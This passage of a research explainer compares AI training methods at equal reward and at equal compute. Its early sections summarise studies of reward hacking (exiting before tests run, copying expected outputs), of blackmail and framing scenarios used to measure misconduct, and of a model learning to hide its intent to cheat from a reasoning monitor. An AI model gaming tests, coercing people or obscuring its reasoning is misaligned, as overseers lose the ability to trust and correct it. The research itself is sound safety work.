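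Comparing methods at equal task performance is difficult once scores level off, because many checkpoints then have the same score, and their side effects can range from none to severe. Interpolating side effects between two of these checkpoints also fails, because the formula divides by the difference between their scores, which is zero. One solution is to compare the first checkpoint from each method that reaches the target score, and to report separately how side effects change with further training.

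"Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference, and an effect too small to detect could still be present. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the safe checkpoints with the same benchmark they used to measure safety, which may make early stopping look slightly better than it is. Under adversarial prompts, one early-stopped Qwen model behaved about as badly as the fully trained version, but an early-stopped DeepSeek model did no worse than its secure-code counterpart.

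The result also depends on the task. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could reach 90% of the task skill without misalignment. Part of this is unavoidable, because the test includes questions about harm and safety and so partly measures what the models were trained to do. Truthfulness was easier to preserve. It declined in six of the medical cases, and in four of those, stopping early avoided the decline while keeping at least 90% of the task skill.

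GPT-4o's fine-tuning service provides no intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of the task performance, and its misalignment gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. As with forgetting, aggressive training settings seem to cause much of the damage attributed to the method or the data.

Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Researchers who compare training methods on small models might therefore find no misconduct with any method and wrongly conclude that the methods are equally safe.

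### Same exploit, different misconduct

RL can also cause emergent misalignment if a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. Stopping early is less useful here, because the model may be cheating long before anyone notices. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change what the model learns from cheating by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as asking for code that works only on the given test cases. They leave the request out when people use the model. The model then shows the behaviour in training because it was asked to, so training is less likely to make it the default. Prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training also tend to prevent it better afterwards.

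Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation with RL in an experiment close to an equal-reward comparison. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. An honest solution would fail, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected outputs. The prompts hinted at both tricks. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so about 100% of the time.

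They then measured misconduct in other settings. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. An automated auditor also talked with the model and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour. The overall score averaged ten measures.

Models that learned to cheat under ordinary training prompts became clearly more misaligned. Models whose training prompts described cheating as acceptable also learned to exploit the tests, but they scored about the same on misconduct as models that never learned to cheat. No one could have told the two cheating groups apart by their reward, because both earned it with the same exploits.

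Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before RL, so that a developer would not need to control the later training prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even in debates designed to change its position. But after RL, it did worse on all ten measures than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

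These models learned to cheat sooner, so at equal steps they had spent longer cheating. That probably doesn't explain their higher scores, because once every response in a group cheats successfully, GRPO has no differences in reward left to learn from. So misconduct stayed level after cheating reached its maximum. SFT has no such limit, which may be why misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs kept growing after the models had learned the task.

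The documents alone caused some misconduct before RL, mostly in the test with the monitoring system, but the gap after RL remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. But documents could also create a new association. When Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, RL made its ethical answers more consequentialist.

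These results come from one model and one set of problems, with four or five runs per condition. An earlier study at Anthropic also found that inoculation prompts kept cheating from leading to other misconduct, but a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

Inoculation can also leave misconduct that an ordinary test won't find. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code under a prompt that told them to be malicious and evil. This reduced misalignment in the standard test, but harmless prompts that looked nothing like the training prompt still brought out substantial misalignment. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A comparison at equal reward should therefore test misconduct under several system prompts, since a method may have removed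 it only under the default one.

### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

Many developers look for misconduct in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In an experiment reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during RL when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so this measure can improve while misconduct continues. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong optimization pressure on written reasoning.

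The experiment shows that a metric can mislead, but it does not compare training methods at equal reward. The same effect could easily determine the result of such a comparison. Suppose two methods reach equal reward and take equally many shortcuts, but one also trains the model's reasoning to look clean. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would rate that method as safer. To avoid this, the experimenter has to count shortcuts from what the model did, for example by checking its code against hidden tests or searching its logs for edits to the grading script.

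## When is equal compute the better comparison?

Comparing two methods at equal reward leaves out how much compute each needs to reach that reward. Suppose one method reaches a score in 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and another needs 50,000. A developer with only 10,000 GPU-hours can't reach that score with the second method, however few side effects it has there.

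Equal compute has other advantages. An experimenter fixes the compute before training starts, so matching on it can't select lucky runs of one method and unlucky runs of another. Compute also doesn't depend on a reward model that one method may have learned to exploit. An equal-compute comparison can include methods that can't reach a given score. And a developer who intends to use all the available compute needs to know the side effects at that point.

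### Curves that cross

The result at one budget may not hold at another. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Every 100 steps they measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems. They describe its growth with compute $C$ by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

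$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the score before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81 times as much compute if $B = 1$, and 9 times as much if $B = 2$.

Two hypothetical methods, X and Y, both start at 0.20 and have $B = 1$. X has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while Y has a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours.

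| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 7,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 27,000 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

X is better below 7,000 GPU-hours and Y above. The table also shows how many GPU-hours each method needs to reach a particular score. X reaches 0.50 after 3,000 GPU-hours and Y after 4,500, but only Y can reach 0.65.

Khatri and colleagues found that some settings slow early progress but raise the ceiling. When they allowed responses of about 14,000 tokens, the fitted midpoint was about 2,500 GPU-hours and the ceiling was 0.610. With 32,000 tokens, the midpoint was about 11,300 GPU-hours and the ceiling was 0.645. Larger batches had the same effect. They recommend choosing the option with the higher ceiling first and improving speed afterwards, which is good advice for anyone who has enough compute to train past the point where the curves cross.

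A fitted ceiling depends on the whole training recipe, not just the algorithm. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same study's final recipe, which differed in several other ways.

The sigmoid also never falls, so it can't describe training that deteriorates. Their version of GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its responses ran past the length limit. The law describes task accuracy because automatic checkers marked the answers. With a learned reward model, a higher ceiling on the proxy could just mean more room for overoptimization.

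### Can a developer find the ceiling in time?

On their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so they treat 0.02 as the margin of error. The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the formula. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours predicted 1.0, whereas the sigmoid predicted 0.645, close to where the run levelled off.

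Few teams can train long enough to reach the plateau. Cheng, Huang and colleagues write in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) that it usually lies "far beyond the reach of most compute-constrained RL training". They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code. They fitted both the sigmoid and a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable.

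They separated only when training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler law, which has no ceiling. The run with code levelled off on several benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicts.

The fitted ceilings were uncertain. For the run with code, the ceiling on one programming benchmark was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in training steps. For the mathematics run, the ceiling on the same benchmark was 1.0, the highest value the fit allowed, and the midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also uses the simpler law because the ceiling can't be estimated reliably from shorter runs. Unless both runs have clearly started to level off, a comparison should report scores at the compute each run used and make no claim about which method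 has the higher ceiling.

### Dividing the same budget

Two runs can also use the same budget in very different ways. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure RL compute by the number of responses the model generates in training:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems in each batch, $n$ is the number of attempts at each problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, about a million responses is enough for 4,000 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 500 updates with 64.

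They tried many such divisions with GRPO, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter model. Scores rose quickly and then levelled off with few attempts per problem, but rose more slowly and for longer with more attempts. The best number of attempts therefore grew with the budget. On problems that the original model solved 30–60% of the time, the best number reached 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better. The best number stopped growing earlier on harder problems and when the training set was small.

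How the compute budget is divided affects comparisons between algorithms. If an experimenter gives two algorithms 8 attempts per problem at every budget, the results at large budgets could mostly reflect how well each performs with too few attempts. A fair test at equal compute therefore requires tuning the division for each algorithm, ideally at each budget.

The best way to divide the compute budget also depends on the measure of success. On hard problems, training with more attempts per problem raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in four tries, while training with fewer attempts was better for the share it solved all four times. A developer who needs reliable answers might therefore divide the budget differently from one who can check several answers and keep the right one.

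### Equal tokens or equal time?

"Equal compute" can mean equal numbers of updates, equal numbers of generated tokens or equal training time. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) compared methods in all three ways.

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right. A *dense reward* gives separate credit to each part. One version cuts a solution at five places, has the model complete it four times from each cut, and counts how many completions end correctly. If the success rate rises from one cut to the next, the part in between gets positive credit. These extra completions used 91% of the tokens generated in training.

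After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the dense reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on mathematics than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But 12.25 million tokens was enough for 584 updates of ordinary GRPO and only 50 with the dense reward. The table shows by how many percentage points four alternatives beat ordinary GRPO.

| Method | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
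|---|---|---|
| Dense reward, four completions per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Dense reward, one completion per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Choosing training problems | +0.8 | +0.5 |

The dense rewards lose less at equal time than at equal tokens because the GPU generates the extra completions in large batches and never trains on them. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO took about three times as long as the version with four completions. The critic was slightly ahead at equal tokens but slightly behind at equal time. It uses no extra tokens because it predicts success from the model's internal state, but fitting it adds almost a quarter to the training time.

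The last method trains on problems that the model has about an even chance of solving. It stayed ahead on both measures, but ordinary GRPO came within half a point of it after Singh and colleagues retuned the learning rate. They also found that the method reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens and about 86% of the training time.

Training time depends on the hardware and software, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts arithmetic operations instead. This count leaves out the time processors sit idle. Khatri and colleagues got faster progress per GPU-hour from a system that overlaps generation with training, partly because it spends less time waiting. An operation count would not show that part of the gain, which matters to a developer who rents GPUs by the hour.

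### Rankings that change with model size

Testing methods on a small model saves compute, but the results may not hold for a larger one. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the same code base and nearly the same settings. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

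| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the smaller model and the best on the larger one. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, while the runs on smaller models trained all the weights. That probably doesn't explain the reversal, because LoRA made little difference to these three methods at 3 billion parameters.

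Much of the reversal seems to come from the format of the answers. Li's main scoring method requires a particular format. With more lenient answer extraction, SFT's score at 7 billion parameters rises by 3.9 points and SimPO's falls by 4.9, which cuts SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to 0.6. Li also used the same learning rate for every method and size, so some methods may have been further from their best settings than others.

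A version of GRPO did best at 1.5 billion parameters, with 58.0%, but Li had no online RL results at 7 billion, so the study can't show whether RL keeps its lead on larger models.

Method rankings can change with model size, which is a problem for both kinds of comparison. At 1.5 billion parameters, these results would rule out SimPO for any target above 40%, but the 7-billion-parameter model was already well above 40% before training began. Before relying on a small-scale result, a developer should repeat the comparison for the leading methods at one larger size, preferably close to the final model's.

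### Scores that one method never reaches

We can't compare two methods at equal reward if one of them can't reach the target reward. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the original model once, keeps the correct ones and trains on them by imitation. The comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model and generated counting problems with whole-number answers.

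On problems of mixed difficulty, GRPO and rejection sampling both had 19,200 sampled answers to learn from. GRPO raised accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8%, while rejection sampling raised it only to 69.6%, a gain that could be noise. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of rejection sampling and only one for GRPO. On a slightly smaller set of problems, three rounds of rejection sampling, each using the latest model, closed only about 30% of the gap.

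As a side effect, GRPO's answers also grew longer, and 8.7% of them hit the length limit on the main test, compared with 2.0% for rejection sampling. Rejection sampling never reaches 78% accuracy, so the two methods' answer lengths can't be compared at that level. An early GRPO checkpoint would allow a comparison at 69%, but Chaudhry tested each run only at its last step. It's therefore unclear whether the long answers come from GRPO itself or from the higher accuracy.

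If a method doesn't reach the target proxy reward, it may have a low ceiling, need more compute, or have poor settings. A report should therefore give the highest score each method reached and how much compute it used. Comparing the methods at a lower score is fair, but it can't show what would happen at the target.

### Costs paid with every answer

Equal-reward comparisons can also hide differences in inference compute, since best-of-n generates $n$ samples for each answer, while an RL-trained model generates only one.

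By the usual formula for its KL divergence, best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats, and each further nat multiplies that number by about 2.7. The formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, so the true number of samples can't be lower. A developer may not need 10 nats, since best-of-n uses less KL than RL to reach the same proxy reward. But well before 10 nats, small gains in reward already require many more samples. If rewards are normally distributed, going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises the average gain from 3.2 standard deviations to only 4.3.

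Scoring the samples also takes compute. *Behavior-Flow Q-Gradient Transport* (2026) measures this for policies that choose actions in control tasks. Picking the best of 32 actions took 89 times as much computation as generating one, because two scoring networks evaluated every candidate. The figure for a language model would depend on the size of its reward model.

*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a one-time cost pays off:

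$$N^* = \frac{\text{one-time cost}}{\text{saving per use}}$$

Suppose RL training takes as much compute as generating 30 million answers, and the trained model matches the reward of best-of-16. Each answer from the trained model then saves 15 samples, so RL uses less total compute after 2 million answers, ignoring the compute used for scoring. If best-of-n needed 60,000 samples to match the trained model, RL would use less after about 500 answers. A research group with a few hundred hard questions could reasonably choose best-of-n, while a company with a popular chatbot would almost certainly choose RL.

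Filtering can also reach scores that training doesn't. Chaudhry's original model solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO models did. Anyone with a reliable way to check answers could get that accuracy without training by generating up to 64 answers per problem.

Training a model to imitate best-of-n, as BoNBoN does, avoids the repeated sampling, but *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of this makes the model only as good as best-of-n from the original. Another option is to keep best-of-n and train the model for use with it. Such a model could look poor if judged on single samples, so experimenters should measure both reward and side effects on the complete system that people will use.

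### Which comparison for which decision?

A developer choosing how to spend a training budget should compare methods at equal compute, measured in the unit they pay for, such as GPU-hours for rented hardware. If the budget might grow, they should compare the methods at larger budgets too, because the method that does best at one budget may not do best at another.

Equal reward is the better starting point for a developer choosing which finished model to deploy. The training is already paid for, and the developer needs to find the model with the fewest side effects among those that are good enough. The comparison should also include the cost of generating each answer, especially if one candidate uses best-of-n.

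Researchers need scores at several compute budgets to decide whether a method deserves a larger run, but they need to compare methods at equal reward to learn whether one causes a side effect or only optimizes faster. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that a benchmark gain can come from a higher performance ceiling, a faster approach to the same ceiling or a change in what the test measures, and a single score can't distinguish these.

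Researchers should report both comparisons when they disagree about which method is better, or when someone claims that a method both uses less compute and is safer. This needs few extra runs. If researchers record the tokens, GPU-hours, reward and side effects for each checkpoint, they can make both comparisons from the same data wherever the runs overlap.

Suppose that at a score of 0.50, method X from the invented example has a side-effect score of 6 and method Y has 4. Y is safer at equal reward, but it needs 4,500 GPU-hours to reach that score, compared with 3,000 for X. A reader who sees both results can decide whether a one-third reduction in side effects is worth 50% more compute.
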